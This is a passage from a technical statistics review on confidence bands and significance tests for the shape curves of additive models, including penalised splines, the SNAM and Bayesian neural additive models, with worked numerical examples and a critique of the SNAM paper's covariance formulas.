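Coverage in a single dataset can be above or below the average. In five simulated datasets of 100 points each, Wahba's intervals contained the true curve at 91, 87, 91, 100 and 100 points. The misses also tend to occur in particular places. A penalty flattens peaks and fills in troughs, so the bias is largest there. SAS's *Confidence Intervals for Smoothers* warns that the intervals may cover some points in every repetition and miss others most of the time, especially where the true curve changes rapidly in a small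 region. A doctor studying a narrow peak in risk would therefore be using the band where it is least reliable.

In *Coverage properties of confidence intervals for generalized additive model components* (2012), Marra and Wood extended Nychka's argument to the separate curves of an additive model fitted with any kind of penalised regression spline. In their simulations, coverage averaged across each curve was close to the intended level except when the true effect was nearly a straight line.

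Centring explains why the simplest curves cause trouble. When an effect is nearly straight, the program often chooses a very large λ and fits an exactly straight line. In the three-knot example, the estimates would be −0.45, 0 and 0.45. A centred straight line passes through zero at the average value of x whatever its slope, so the band has zero width at x = 1. If the true height there is 0.1, the band misses it every time the program chooses such a large λ.

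Marra and Wood's remedy is to draw the interval for the curve plus the intercept, so that it includes the uncertainty about the overall level. At x = 1, the fitted value is then the average of all 90 observations, which has a standard error of 0.105, so the interval extends 0.21 to either side and contains 0.1. The mgcv package offers this interval as a plotting option. The basic procedure treats λ as known, but mgcv can also enlarge the covariance matrix to account for the uncertainty in estimating it.

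### Bands for a whole curve

All the intervals so far are pointwise, so each has its own chance of missing the true height. In the three-knot example without a penalty, each interval contains its true height in 95% of samples, but all three contain theirs in only about 88%. A simultaneous band uses a multiple of the standard error larger than 1.96, so that it contains all the true heights at once in at least 95% of samples.

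The simplest way to choose the multiple is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of intervals. With three intervals, each may miss the true value in 1.67% of samples, so each extends 2.39 standard errors, or 0.36, on either side of the estimate.

| x | Estimate | Pointwise 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.79 to −0.21 | −0.86 to −0.14 |
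| 1 | 0.1 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.26 to 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.76 |

An analyst can use a pointwise interval to claim, for instance, that the contribution at x = 2 is between 0.11 and 0.69, but only if they chose x = 2 beforehand and not because the curve looked interesting there. Across-the-function coverage justifies even less about a particular point, because it means only that the band probably contains most of the true curve.

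The simultaneous intervals support several claims at once, including claims suggested by the plot. From the last column, the analyst can state with 95% confidence in both claims together that the effect is below average at 0 and above average at 2. No horizontal line fits between the limits, so the effect is not flat, although a test with a p-value addresses that question more directly. The straight line through −0.45, 0 and 0.45 fits, so the data are compatible with a linear effect.

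*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) explains that Bonferroni bands are valid but tend to be wider than necessary. With three knots this hardly matters, since the smallest multiple that works is 2.34. The excess width grows when the band covers hundreds of neighbouring points, because the errors at those points are nearly the same but the correction counts each one as a separate chance to miss.

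Simulation avoids this waste. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) uses it for a curve of how fast an infection spreads over time. The program draws a set of coefficient errors from N(0, V) and turns it into an error curve with the spline basis. It then divides the curve's height at each point by the standard error there and records the largest absolute value. After many repetitions, the 95% quantile of these maxima is the multiple of the standard error to use.

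*Simultaneous intervals for smooths revisited*, from the blog From the Bottom of the Heap, applies this method to 106 measurements of strontium isotopes in a sediment core. The fitted curve has about 12 effective degrees of freedom. With 10,000 draws and 200 points along the curve, the multiple of the standard error is 3.205, so the band is 1.6 times as wide as the pointwise one. A Bonferroni correction for the 200 points would require 3.66. Of 10,000 curves drawn from the fitted model, 95% lie entirely within the simultaneous band, but only 30% within the pointwise band.

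The blog post corrects an earlier post that took quantiles of the drawn curves at each point and presented the result as a simultaneous band. That band contained only 27% of the drawn curves. Luber and colleagues construct their bands the same way in step 6 of the procedure, so those bands are best read as pointwise too.

The gap between the two kinds of band generally grows as the curve becomes more flexible, because a more flexible curve can leave the band in more ways. *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression* (2026) reports that pointwise bands contained the whole true curve in about 81% of simulations for a quadratic and about 75% for a cubic.

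A larger multiple does not remove bias. The simulation method treats the bias as random with an average of zero, but a penalty may flatten the same peak in every sample. Coverage averaged over the points can still be adequate despite such a local error, but a simultaneous band fails if it misses the true curve anywhere.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Simultaneous inference for additive regression*, therefore remove the main part of the bias first. They estimate the curves with kernel smoothers, which fit short lines to the observations within a moving window. The main part of the bias is proportional to the square of the window's width, so they fit the model with several widths, estimate how each height changes with the squared width, and subtract the bias this implies. In simulations, the coverage of their bands was comparable to that of an ideal procedure that knows all the other curves. They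 add that simultaneous inference for the curves of additive models has received little attention. Their theory covers kernel smoothers, so it does not directly justify simultaneous bands around penalised splines.

### The SNAM's recipe

The SNAM follows the same six steps, except that Luber and colleagues use the empirical Fisher matrix in place of F, because the software calculates the gradients during training anyway. With g_i as the gradient for record i, this matrix is

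F̃ = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

The formula divides by the number of records N, so F̃ measures the information in an average record. The covariance matrix depends on the information in all the records together, which is N · F̃. Luber and colleagues' printed formulas omit the factor N. If an analyst followed them literally in a model without a penalty, every variance would be N times too large and the bands √N times too wide.

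With the 90 observations of the small example, √N is about 9.5, so the intervals would extend 2.8 to either side instead of 0.29. With all 20,640 California records, the bands would be 144 times too wide. Their width would also stay about the same however many records the analyst collected.

The penalty has to be on the same scale. Luber and colleagues minimise the average negative log-likelihood plus λβᵀSβ. Multiplying this criterion by N, to get back to the total log-likelihood, turns the penalty into NλβᵀSβ. The curvature of that term is 2NλS, so the covariance matrix should be

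V = (N · F̃ + 2NλS)⁻¹

whereas the paper gives (F + λS)⁻¹. An analyst who multiplied only F̃ by N would almost remove the penalty from the calculation. The penalty of λ = 5 in the small example, for instance, corresponds to a λ of only 0.028 in Luber and colleagues' criterion. The result would be a band of the width suited to an unpenalised curve, drawn around a penalised one. Luber and colleagues do not say how their software scales the two terms, so the mistake may be only in the printed formulas.

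Assuming the wrong noise variance also distorts the standard errors. Many programs train on squared error, and using half of it as the negative log-likelihood assumes a noise variance of 1. The SNAM's error on the housing data was 0.396 standard deviations of the outcome, which suggests a noise variance of about 0.16. Assuming a variance of 1 here would make the standard errors from an unpenalised empirical matrix about six times too large, even after multiplication by N.

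Even with correct scaling, F̃ may be a poor estimate. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) studied the matrix mainly as a tool for training. They found that it approaches the true Fisher matrix only if the model is correct, there are enough data for its number of parameters, and training has reached the minimum. Luber and colleagues cite this work and reply that they calculate the matrix after training and that a SNAM has few parameters. This is a reasonable answer to the last two conditions, but it doesn't establish that the model is correct.

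That condition matters because F̃ weights each record by its squared residual, as Kunstner and colleagues show for bell-shaped noise with an assumed variance of 1. Suppose the noise variance at x = 2 in the small example is really 4, while the model assumes 1 everywhere. The true standard error of the average outcome there, before centring, is 0.37. The ordinary Fisher matrix gives 0.18 because it relies on the assumed variance. The empirical matrix treats the larger residuals as extra information, so the standard error falls to 0.09 and the band would be narrowest where the data are noisiest.

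The standard correction for this is to multiply the empirical matrix on both sides by the inverse of the ordinary one, which gives the correct 0.37 in this example. But a SNAM doesn't require substituting the empirical matrix for the ordinary one. Kunstner and colleagues call the true Fisher matrix the safer choice and say it is often no harder to compute. For a spline with fixed knots and bell-shaped noise, it is the matrix in step 1. That matrix requires only the basis functions and an estimate of the noise variance, and it is easy to compute with fewer than 2,400 coefficients.

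Luber and colleagues draw bands around the fitted curves for the California data but do not report a coverage study. Because the true curves are unknown, we cannot tell from the plots whether the bands have the right width. Marra and Wood's results are only partly reassuring, because their argument requires λ to be close to its best value, and Luber and colleagues chose their penalties by trying a few configurations. A SNAM's knots may also move during training. If the covariance formula treats them as fixed, it does not account for this movement.

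The bands could have been checked with a simulation that keeps the real features, generates prices from a known additive function, refits the SNAM a few hundred times, and counts how many points of the true curves lie inside the bands. If the bands were 144 times too wide, the first few refits would show it, because the bands would contain every point of every true curve with plenty of room to spare.

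## Testing whether a feature has an effect

A confidence band shows which heights are plausible at each point of a curve, but readers often want to know whether the feature contributes anything at all. They can't tell by checking whether the band includes zero, because a centred curve has to cross zero somewhere, and even the band around a strong effect includes zero near the crossing. A hypothesis test summarises the whole curve in one number and compares it with what a feature with no effect would produce. Luber and colleagues count such tests among the things a SNAM offers beyond a plot.

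### The null hypothesis and the test statistic

The null hypothesis is that the shape function is zero everywhere:

H0: f_j(x) = 0 for every value x of feature j

In the example with three knots, the estimated heights are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with 30 observations at each knot and a noise variance of 1. For a curve without a penalty, the test statistic is the sum of the squared heights, each multiplied by the number of observations at its knot and divided by the noise variance:

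T = 30 · (0.5² + 0.1² + 0.4²) / 1 = 30 · 0.42 = 12.6

If the feature has no effect, the heights differ from zero only through noise, and T follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of two squared independent draws from a standard bell curve. There are 2 degrees of freedom because the three heights average zero, so any two of them determine the third. T would then average 2 and exceed 5.99 in 5% of samples. The probability of a value of at least 12.6 would be exp(−12.6/2), or about 0.002, so the data are strong evidence of an effect.

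With the same averages but only 5 observations at each knot, T is 5 · 0.42 = 2.1 and the p-value is 0.35. A feature with no effect would produce a curve at least this pronounced in more than a third of samples. The effect plot would be identical to the one from the larger sample, but only the larger sample provides evidence of an effect. With these averages, the p-value first falls below 0.05 at 15 observations per knot.

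The hypothesis that a feature has no effect differs from the hypothesis that its effect is a straight line, although the two are easy to confuse in software output. The best-fitting line has heights of −0.45, 0 and 0.45, which contribute 30 · 0.405 = 12.15 to T. Deviations from the line contribute the remaining 0.45. To test whether the effect is straight, the analyst compares this 0.45 with a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.50. The data therefore show that the feature has an effect but provide no evidence that the effect is nonlinear. A small p-value next to a "smooth term" usually comes from a test of the no-effect hypothesis, so it doesn't justify calling an effect nonlinear.

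When the errors of the estimated heights are correlated, as they are for most curves, the general formula is T = f̂ᵀV⁻¹f̂, where f̂ is the vector of estimated heights and V is their covariance matrix, calculated from the covariance of the coefficients. If V has no inverse, as after centring, a pseudo-inverse replaces V⁻¹. The formula contains no individual coefficient, and meaningful parameters are useful here because they allow V to be calculated. Any method that gave a valid V for a network's curve could use the same statistic.

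An error in V makes T wrong too. If an analyst used the covariance formula as Luber and colleagues print it, without the factor N, T in the example would be 90 times too small (0.14 instead of 12.6), and the p-value would be 0.93 instead of 0.002.

### Wood's test for penalised curves

A smoothing penalty complicates the choice of V. With λ = 5, the three-knot curve has a variance of 1/30 in its tilt and 1/60 in its bend, so inverting V multiplies the squared tilt by 30 and the squared bend by 60. The data are equally informative about both, so the extra weight on the bend comes only from the penalty.

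In a curve with many basis functions, the penalty holds the most wiggly components very close to zero. Their variances are tiny and their multipliers are huge, so a full inverse gives the most weight to the components for which the data provide the least evidence. These components also distort the comparison with the chi-square distribution. Under the null hypothesis, each component adds its effective degrees of freedom to T on average, which is 1 for the tilt and 0.5 for the bend in the example. A curve with 19 free components but only 3 effective degrees of freedom would therefore have an average T of 3. An analyst comparing it with a chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, whose mean is 19, would almost never detect an effect.

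Wood (2013), in *On p-values for smooth components of an extended generalized additive model*, therefore proposed the statistic

T_r = f̂ᵀ V^(r−) f̂

where V is the Bayesian covariance matrix of the heights at the observations. V^(r−) is an inverse built from only the r components with the largest variances, and it ignores the rest. Wood sets r to the curve's effective degrees of freedom, so that the test uses about as many components as the data really determined. His justification for the Bayesian matrix is that the intervals based on it have good across-the-function coverage. The test requires neither further model fits nor simulations, and it also works for outcomes whose noise does not follow a bell curve.

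Effective degrees of freedom are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them can cause serious errors. Wood warns that r must be chosen carefully, and the three-knot model shows why. Suppose λ is still 5 and the penalised heights are 0.15, −0.3 and 0.15, which form a U shape with no tilt. The centred curve has 1.5 effective degrees of freedom.

| Value of r | Components in the test | T_r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
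| 1 (rounded down) | tilt | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | tilt and half of the bend | 4.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 (rounded up) | tilt and bend | 8.1 | 0.017 |

Rounding down discards the only component in which the data show anything. Wood avoids the problem by giving the last component a fractional weight. (The full formula also includes a product of the last two components, which is zero for this curve.)

With a fractional r, the null distribution is no longer an ordinary chi-square distribution. If k is the whole part of r and ν the fraction, it is the distribution of

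χ²(k − 1) + ν1 · χ²(1) + ν2 · χ²(1)

where χ²(m) stands for an independent chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom. The weights are ν1 = (1 + ν + √(1 − ν²))/2 and ν2 = 1 + ν − ν1. For r = 1.5 they are about 1.18 and 0.32. This sum has mean r and variance 2r, just as a chi-square variable with r degrees of freedom would. If the noise variance is an estimate, the calculation also has to allow for the error in that estimate.

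Wood's mgcv manual, *Mixed GAM Computation Vehicle with Automatic Smoothness Estimation*, describes the p-values as close to correctly distributed under the null hypothesis unless the data determine the smoothing parameters poorly. The test treats λ as known. If the program chooses a λ that is far too small, the curve follows the noise and the test counts the resulting wiggles as evidence of an effect. The likelihood-based method of choosing λ works best because it tends to avoid this error. When Wood repeated an earlier simulation study by other researchers, the test detected real effects about as often as the method they had recommended, which requires normally distributed noise and refitting the model. When used to check for a smooth interaction, Wood's test gave p-values that were slightly too low.

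Another approach is to fit the model with and without the feature and compare the two likelihoods. *Local and global asymptotic inference in smoothing spline models* (2012) develops such a test for a single penalised curve and finds that the null distribution is nearly chi-square, with degrees of freedom that grow with the sample size. The same approach can test whether a curve belongs to a simpler family, such as straight lines.

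For additive models, Wood considers the comparison of two fits less reliable than the test on a single fit. The p-values from the comparison are usually slightly too low, and often far too low for terms that the penalty can shrink to zero. Adding a feature can also make the other curves smoother, so that the larger model has fewer effective degrees of freedom and still fits better. The model without the feature is then not the simpler one, and testing one against the other rarely makes sense.

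### AIC, BIC and penalties that remove features

Luber and colleagues also mention model selection with AIC and BIC, two scores that balance fit against complexity. For a model with k parameters and n observations,

AIC = −2 · log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + k · ln(n)

and the analyst prefers the model with the lower score. In the three-knot example without a penalty, removing the feature raises the first term by T and saves two parameters. AIC therefore keeps the feature if T is above 4, and BIC keeps it if T is above 2 · ln(n). The table applies these rules to the same three heights at different sample sizes.

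| Observations per knot | T | p-value | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.35 | remove | remove |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.12 | keep | remove |
| 15 | 6.3 | 0.043 | keep | remove |
| 30 | 12.6 | 0.002 | keep | keep |

AIC and BIC have error rates too, although software does not usually display them. If a useless feature adds two parameters to the model, AIC keeps it in 13.5% of samples, whatever the sample size. BIC keeps it with probability 1/n, where n is the sample size, so BIC becomes stricter as the sample grows. AIC suits an analyst who wants good predictions and doesn't mind an occasional useless feature, but being kept by AIC is weaker evidence of an effect than passing a 5% test.

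For penalised curves, k is usually the effective degrees of freedom. This conventional version of AIC is flawed because it counts the parameters as if λ had been known in advance, although the program chose λ to suit the data. In *Smoothing Parameter and Model Selection for General Smooth Models*, Wood, Pya and Säfken (2016) simulated 500 observations from a model with four curves and tried adding a set of 40 group effects, such as differences between hospitals. When the groups had no effect, AIC should have favoured the larger model in roughly 16% of cases, the usual rate for one superfluous parameter. The conventional version favoured it in more than 70%.

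An alternative based on the marginal likelihood erred in the other direction, with 3.5%. Wood and colleagues derived a correction that adds the uncertainty about λ to the parameter count, and it performed well. When an ordinary curve replaced the group effects, the versions differed much less, though the corrected one still had the smallest bias. In a SNAM, the analyst picks the penalties after trying several configurations, and neither version accounts for those trials.

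The package can also remove features during fitting, using additional penalties that can shrink an entire curve to zero. This is convenient when there are many candidate features, but a feature's remaining in the model is again weak evidence that it has an effect. In the simplest case, with a single coefficient whose penalty is chosen by marginal likelihood, the penalized estimate is nonzero whenever the square of the unpenalized estimate exceeds its sampling variance. This happens in 32% of samples when the true coefficient is zero. Removal doesn't establish that a feature has no effect either, because a small sample may not justify the additional complexity.

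### Absence of evidence

A large p-value means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a substantial one. In the example with 5 observations per knot, the 95% interval for the height at x = 0 runs from −1.22 to 0.22, so the true contribution there could be more than twice the estimate.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a given effect. If the true heights were exactly −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the test would reject the null hypothesis in about 23% of samples with 5 observations per knot and in about 90% with 30. The smaller study would therefore usually give a non-significant result even though the feature matters. To claim that an effect is negligible, an analyst should decide which heights would be too small to matter, then check that a simultaneous band stays within those limits.

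Concurvity causes the same problem in large samples. The usual tests assess each feature assuming that all the others remain in the model. The earlier pair of features had a correlation of 0.95, and each coefficient had a standard error of 0.32 with 100 records. If both estimates are 0.2, neither is close to significant, but a joint test gives T = 15.6 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.0004. An analyst who removed both features because of their separate p-values would discard a clear effect. It is safer to remove one feature at a time and refit, or to test the correlated features as a group.

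### Many features and selection on the same data

At the 5% level, each test of a useless feature has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 useless features and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With eight features, as in the California data, the chance would be 34% if none had an effect. A Bonferroni correction for 20 features requires a p-value below 0.0025, and the example's p-value of 0.002 would just pass.

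The correction has to account for every feature the analyst tried, including those left out of the final report. Suppose an analyst plots 20 curves, keeps the most striking one, and tests it on the same data. Even if all 20 features are useless, the result will be significant 64% of the time, and the report will show only one test.

Automatic selection can cause a subtler error. In *Estimation and Uniform Inference in Sparse High-Dimensional Additive Models*, Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) consider analysts who use the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then run an ordinary regression on the terms it kept. The lasso rarely drops terms that strongly predict the outcome. The harmful mistakes are dropping weak predictors that are highly correlated with the feature of interest.

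For example, suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, the first has no effect, and the second has a true coefficient of 0.15. With 100 records and a noise variance of 1, a regression that leaves out the second feature gives the first an average coefficient of 0.135, with a standard error of 0.10. The first feature is then significant at the 5% level in about 27% of samples.

Bach and colleagues address this problem by running the lasso a second time, with one of the basis functions of the feature of interest as the outcome. The final regression includes every term that either run selected, which protects against moderate selection mistakes. They repeat this for each basis function and build a simultaneous band for the whole curve. The second run resembles the auxiliary fit in the corrected air-pollution analyses, which predicted pollution from time and weather. In both cases, the analyst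 needs to know how the feature of interest depends on the others, even where this hardly improves prediction of the original outcome.

Choosing the number of knots also uses the data. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) studies a case in which cross-validation picks between two and five knots for a spline, and a test then checks whether the outcome is associated with the feature at all. The ordinary chi-square distribution does not account for the choice of knots. The proposed method trains a network to approximate the distribution of the estimates under the null hypothesis, given that cross-validation chose the same number of knots.

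Data splitting is simpler. The analyst makes all choices on one part of the data and runs the test on the other. This reduces the test's power, because it uses fewer observations. If the example's 90 observations were split in half and the averages stayed the same, the p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.043.

### Small effects in large samples

With enough data, a test detects effects too small to matter. If we divide the example's heights by ten, they become −0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. With 20,640 observations, the size of the California data, spread evenly over the three knots, T is 6,880 · 0.0042 = 28.9 and the p-value is about one in two million. Yet the feature accounts for only 0.14% of the variance of the outcome.

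In datasets of this size, most features with any connection to the outcome will be significant, and features that only compensate for a flaw in the model may be too. The p-value is then of little use, and the height of the curve, with its band, is more informative. A report should therefore state how much the feature's effect changes the prediction over a realistic range of its values.

### Dependent observations

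The calculation of T counts each observation as new evidence. Adding five copies of each record to the study with 5 observations per knot would give it 30 per knot. The averages would stay the same, but T would rise from 2.1 to 12.6 and the p-value would fall from 0.35 to 0.002. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, but repeated measurements of one person, or measurements of neighbouring areas, can be nearly identical.

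Baayen, van Rij and colleagues (2016), in *Autocorrelated errors in experimental data in the language sciences*, show how much this matters for additive models. One of their datasets contains the pitch of 12 speakers' voices as they read 40 compounds such as "money market fund" aloud. Each of the 480 recordings provides 100 measurements over time. The errors follow one another closely, so the model includes the rule

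error now = ρ · previous error + new noise

with ρ = 0.98. If the errors followed this rule exactly, 100 successive measurements would tell us about as much about their average as two independent ones.

The original study had found that the course of the pitch depended on compound type, defined by stress and structure. Baayen and colleagues found little support for this once their model allowed for the dependence and gave each speaker and each compound its own curve. A simpler model without compound type fitted equally well. They attribute the change mainly to the curves for individual compounds. When they replaced those curves with straight lines, the effect of compound type became fully significant again. Although a speaker's 100 measurements of one compound provide a lot of information about that compound, the evidence about compound types comes from only 40 compounds.

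Allowing for dependence can also change the shape of an effect. In a dataset with 207,600 measurements of brain activity, the effect of word frequency looked curved when the model treated the errors as independent. With ρ = 0.85 it became a straight line, and some of the confidence intervals widened. The adjustment can make a result more significant. In a third experiment, on reading speed, better modelling of each participant's practice and fatigue moved the estimate for one predictor from 1.87 to 2.16 standard errors from zero. Setting ρ too high introduces artificial patterns into the errors, so the analyst has to check the errors that remain after the adjustment.

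### Knots that the data choose

SNAMs with learnable knots have a further difficulty. Take the simplest curve with a movable knot:

f(x) = β · max(0, x − κ)

The curve is flat up to κ and has slope β beyond it. Under the null hypothesis that β is zero, the curve is zero wherever κ lies, so the knot has no true position to estimate. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Davies (1977, 1987). In *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package*, Muggeo (2012) explained to a user who wanted a p-value for such a breakpoint that the breakpoint does not exist if the slopes on both sides are equal, so the sensible hypothesis to test is that they are equal.

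The usual theory requires the data to contain information about every parameter, and here they contain none about κ. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to κ is proportional to β, so at β = 0 the row of the Fisher information matrix for κ is zero and the matrix has no inverse. Similarly, when all the weights of a feature in a SNAM are zero, its knots can move without changing any prediction. Under the hypothesis the analyst wants to test, the knots are therefore as unidentifiable as the weights of a NAM. Piepho and Ogutu (2003), in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*, note that standard likelihood theory does not apply for this reason. *Admissibility of the likelihood ratio test when a nuisance parameter is present* (1996) confirms that the likelihood ratio no longer has its usual chi-square distribution.

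The test for β produces too many false positives. For any knot position fixed in advance, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom under the null hypothesis. But training moves the knot to where the curve fits best, so the analyst gets the largest statistic over all positions. If ten positions gave independent results, the largest would exceed the 5% critical value in 40% of samples. Neighbouring positions give similar results, so the true rate is lower than 40% but still above 5%.

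The Davies test corrects for this search. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the program by default runs an ordinary test at each of ten evenly spaced positions, takes the smallest p-value, and adjusts it using all ten statistics. The adjusted p-value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative.

Qu, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Linear spline index regression model*, obtain the limit by simulation instead. Their null hypothesis is that the effect is a straight line with no knot. They compute a statistic at 100 possible knot positions and take the largest. To see how large it would be by chance, they multiply each observation's contribution by a random draw from a bell curve, recompute the largest statistic, and repeat 1,000 times. In their simulations with 500 and 1,000 observations, the test rejected a true null hypothesis in close to 5% of samples.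 It detected a change in slope of 0.25 almost every time.

Qu and colleagues also applied the test to 414 house sales in and around Taipei. They combined the distance to the nearest metro station, the age of the house and the date of sale into one index, and found a knot with a p-value below 0.001. Prices rose by about 3 units per unit of the index below the knot and by almost 20 above it. However, they had tried several ways of forming the index and kept the one that fitted best. The p-value accounts for the search over knot positions but not for the choice of index, though it is so small that the conclusion may well hold anyway.

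Deciding how many knots a curve needs raises similar difficulties. *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing* (2025) tests one knot against two, both at unknown positions, with only 50 observations. Its method kept the false alarm rate at 5% and had nearly the same power as an ideal test.

Luber and colleagues propose hypothesis tests for the SNAM but report none. They could have used Wood's statistic with fixed knots and a correctly scaled covariance matrix. If the knots were learned, they could have learned the knot positions on one half of the data and run the test on the other.

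Another option is to simulate the null distribution of T. For the average number of bedrooms, whose curve was nearly flat, this would mean fitting a SNAM without that feature, generating several hundred sets of artificial prices from it, and retraining the full model, including its knots, on each set. The p-value would be the share of artificial datasets in which the bedrooms curve produced a T at least as large as the one from the real data.

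## Getting intervals and tests from neural and boosted additive models

Simulating the null distribution for the bedrooms curve requires only a program that fits the model and returns the curve. It doesn't require interpreting the weights, so the same simulation would work for a NAM with 500,000 parameters, given enough compute to retrain it repeatedly. The question is then whether a model needs few parameters to support statements about the process, as Luber and colleagues assume, or whether having few parameters only reduces the compute required.

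### The curve as the target

Horel and Giesecke (2019) gave the main counter-argument in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, four years before the SNAM appeared. Many lists of weights give the same function from features to predictions, but that function's value or slope at a given point is still a well-defined quantity to estimate.

The single ReLU unit from earlier, 3 · max(0, 2x − 1), shows why uncertain weights need not make the height uncertain. At x = 2, a small change in the outgoing weight changes the height by 3 times as much, a change in the incoming weight by 6 times as much, and a change in the bias by 3 times as much. Now raise the incoming weight by 1% (from 2 to 2.02), make the bias 1% larger in size (from −1 to −1.01) and lower the outgoing weight by 1% (from 3 to 2.97). To first order, the height changes by

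6 · 0.02 − 3 · 0.01 − 3 · 0.03 = 0

The Fisher information in this direction is zero, but moving along it doesn't change the curve's height, so even an infinite variance there would add nothing to the curve's uncertainty.

A large network also has more troublesome directions, which change the curve between the recorded values without changing any prediction at those values. Between those values, the data don't determine the curve's height, so the width of an interval has to come from an assumption about smoothness. Splines need such an assumption too. In the three-knot example, the interval at x = 0.5 was narrow only because the model assumed a straight line between the knots.

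Classical intervals and tests never required a model to have few parameters. The smoothing splines in Wahba's coverage argument have about as many coefficients as there are distinct observed values, but the penalty keeps their effective number low. The kernel smoothers of Kim and Choi have no fixed list of coefficients, yet they support both tests and bands. Ren (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Additive Monotone Models under the Fixed Lattice Design*, assumes only that each curve never changes direction. For data on a regular grid with enough distinct values of the feature, this gives pointwise intervals with no smoothing parameter to choose.

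### A Laplace approximation for each subnetwork

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, put intervals around the curves of a NAM with almost the same formula that serves for penalised splines. Close to the trained weights θ*, the curve changes almost linearly when the weights change:

f_j(x; θ) ≈ f_j(x; θ*) + J(x) · (θ − θ*)

J(x) lists how strongly the height at x responds to each weight. For the single unit above, it is (3, 6, 3) at x = 2. Once J(x) has taken the place of the basis functions, the network is a linear model, and the rest of the calculation is familiar:

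1. Assume in advance that the weights of subnetwork j come from a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ_j.
2. Train the network.
3. Add up J(x_i)ᵀJ(x_i) over the records, each multiplied by the curvature of the negative log-likelihood (1/σ² for bell-shaped noise).
4. Add λ_j to the diagonal and invert the result, which gives a covariance matrix Σ_j for the weights.
5. Calculate the variance of the curve's height as J(x)Σ_jJ(x)ᵀ, and draw the interval two standard deviations to either side.

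This is a linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the trained ones. Because the full matrices would be too large, Bouchiat and colleagues also approximate them layer by layer. The result is a credible interval, which has a stated probability of containing the true height if the prior and the approximations are right. That probability may differ from how often such intervals would contain the true height in repeated samples.

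Each subnetwork gets its own matrix, so the calculation for one curve treats all the others as known. Bouchiat and colleagues justify this with an example of two unknown numbers, b1 and b2, each with a prior variance of 100. Their sum is observed to be 20, with a noise variance of 1. Each number has a standard deviation of about 7 when the two are calculated jointly, but only about 1 when they are calculated separately. The joint figure is larger because b1 can rise if b2 falls by the same amount. In a NAM, one curve can likewise shift up while another shifts down, and Bouchiat and colleagues don't want these shifts to widen the intervals.

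The argument is sound for constants, although centring J(x) over the data would also remove the shifts. But when features are correlated, a change in the shape of one curve can also offset a change in another, and separate matrices leave out that uncertainty. In the earlier example of two linear effects with a correlation of 0.95, holding one fixed gave the other a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.32. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller standard error would contain the true coefficient in only about 46% of samples.

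Bouchiat and colleagues acknowledge that the true dependence between subnetworks may be strong. They measure it in a separate calculation and use it to choose pairs of features for joint terms. This can select pairs that don't interact, because two correlated features with purely additive effects also produce a strong dependence.

The method selects features during training by choosing each λ_j to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. If a feature contributes little, a prior that allows many different curves spreads its probability over curves that fit badly, so a larger λ_j gives a higher marginal likelihood. Training therefore raises λ_j until the feature's subnetwork has almost no effect. The method needs no validation data, whereas the ordinary NAM in the comparison set aside an eighth of its training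 records for validation.

In a simulation with one useless feature, this procedure flattened the feature's curve, while the ordinary NAM fitted noise. On 14 benchmark datasets, the Bayesian NAM's average test log-likelihood was better than the ordinary NAM's on 13 and equal on the other. For predicting deaths among 14,960 intensive-care patients, it raised the AUC from 77.6% to 79.6%. With ten joint terms it reached 80.2%, close to the 80.6% of an unrestricted boosted-tree model. However, these scores measure how well a model predicts outcomes, and a model can predict well even when its intervals miss the true curves.

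Selection can also make an interval misleading, as the intensive-care data show. The model did not use bicarbonate when it was also given the anion gap, a laboratory measure equal to the sodium concentration minus the concentrations of chloride and bicarbonate. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, the predicted risk rose as bicarbonate fell below 20 milliequivalents per litre. A large λ_j pulls the curve towards zero and also narrows its interval, so a reader of the first model could mistake redundant information for strong evidence that bicarbonate is harmless.

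### Checking the coverage of a network's intervals

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on data with known curves. The models describe effects spread over time, such as deaths in the days after a heatwave. Each exposure has a surface that gives its effect at every level and delay, and summing over the delays gives a single curve.

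They apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer of the subnetwork in question and to the intercept. The outputs of the last hidden layer act as basis functions, and the calculation treats everything before them as fixed. To allow for some of the uncertainty in those earlier layers, they train three networks from different random starts and calculate

variance = average variance within a network + variance between the networks' curves

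The spread between restarts does not measure sampling uncertainty, as the overlaid NAM curves showed. It can even vanish. Bouchiat and colleagues found that NAMs with ordinary units tended to learn nearly the same curves after every restart. Here the first term covers part of the sampling uncertainty, and the second adds the instability of training. Including the second term raised coverage in all four simulated settings.

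Helmersson and colleagues generated 200 datasets of 5,000 daily counts from each setting's true surface. The table shows the average share of the true cumulative curve that the nominal 95% intervals contained.

| True surface | Neural model | Splines chosen by an AIC-type score | Penalised splines | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 85.0% | 79.5% | 65.4% | 75.2% |
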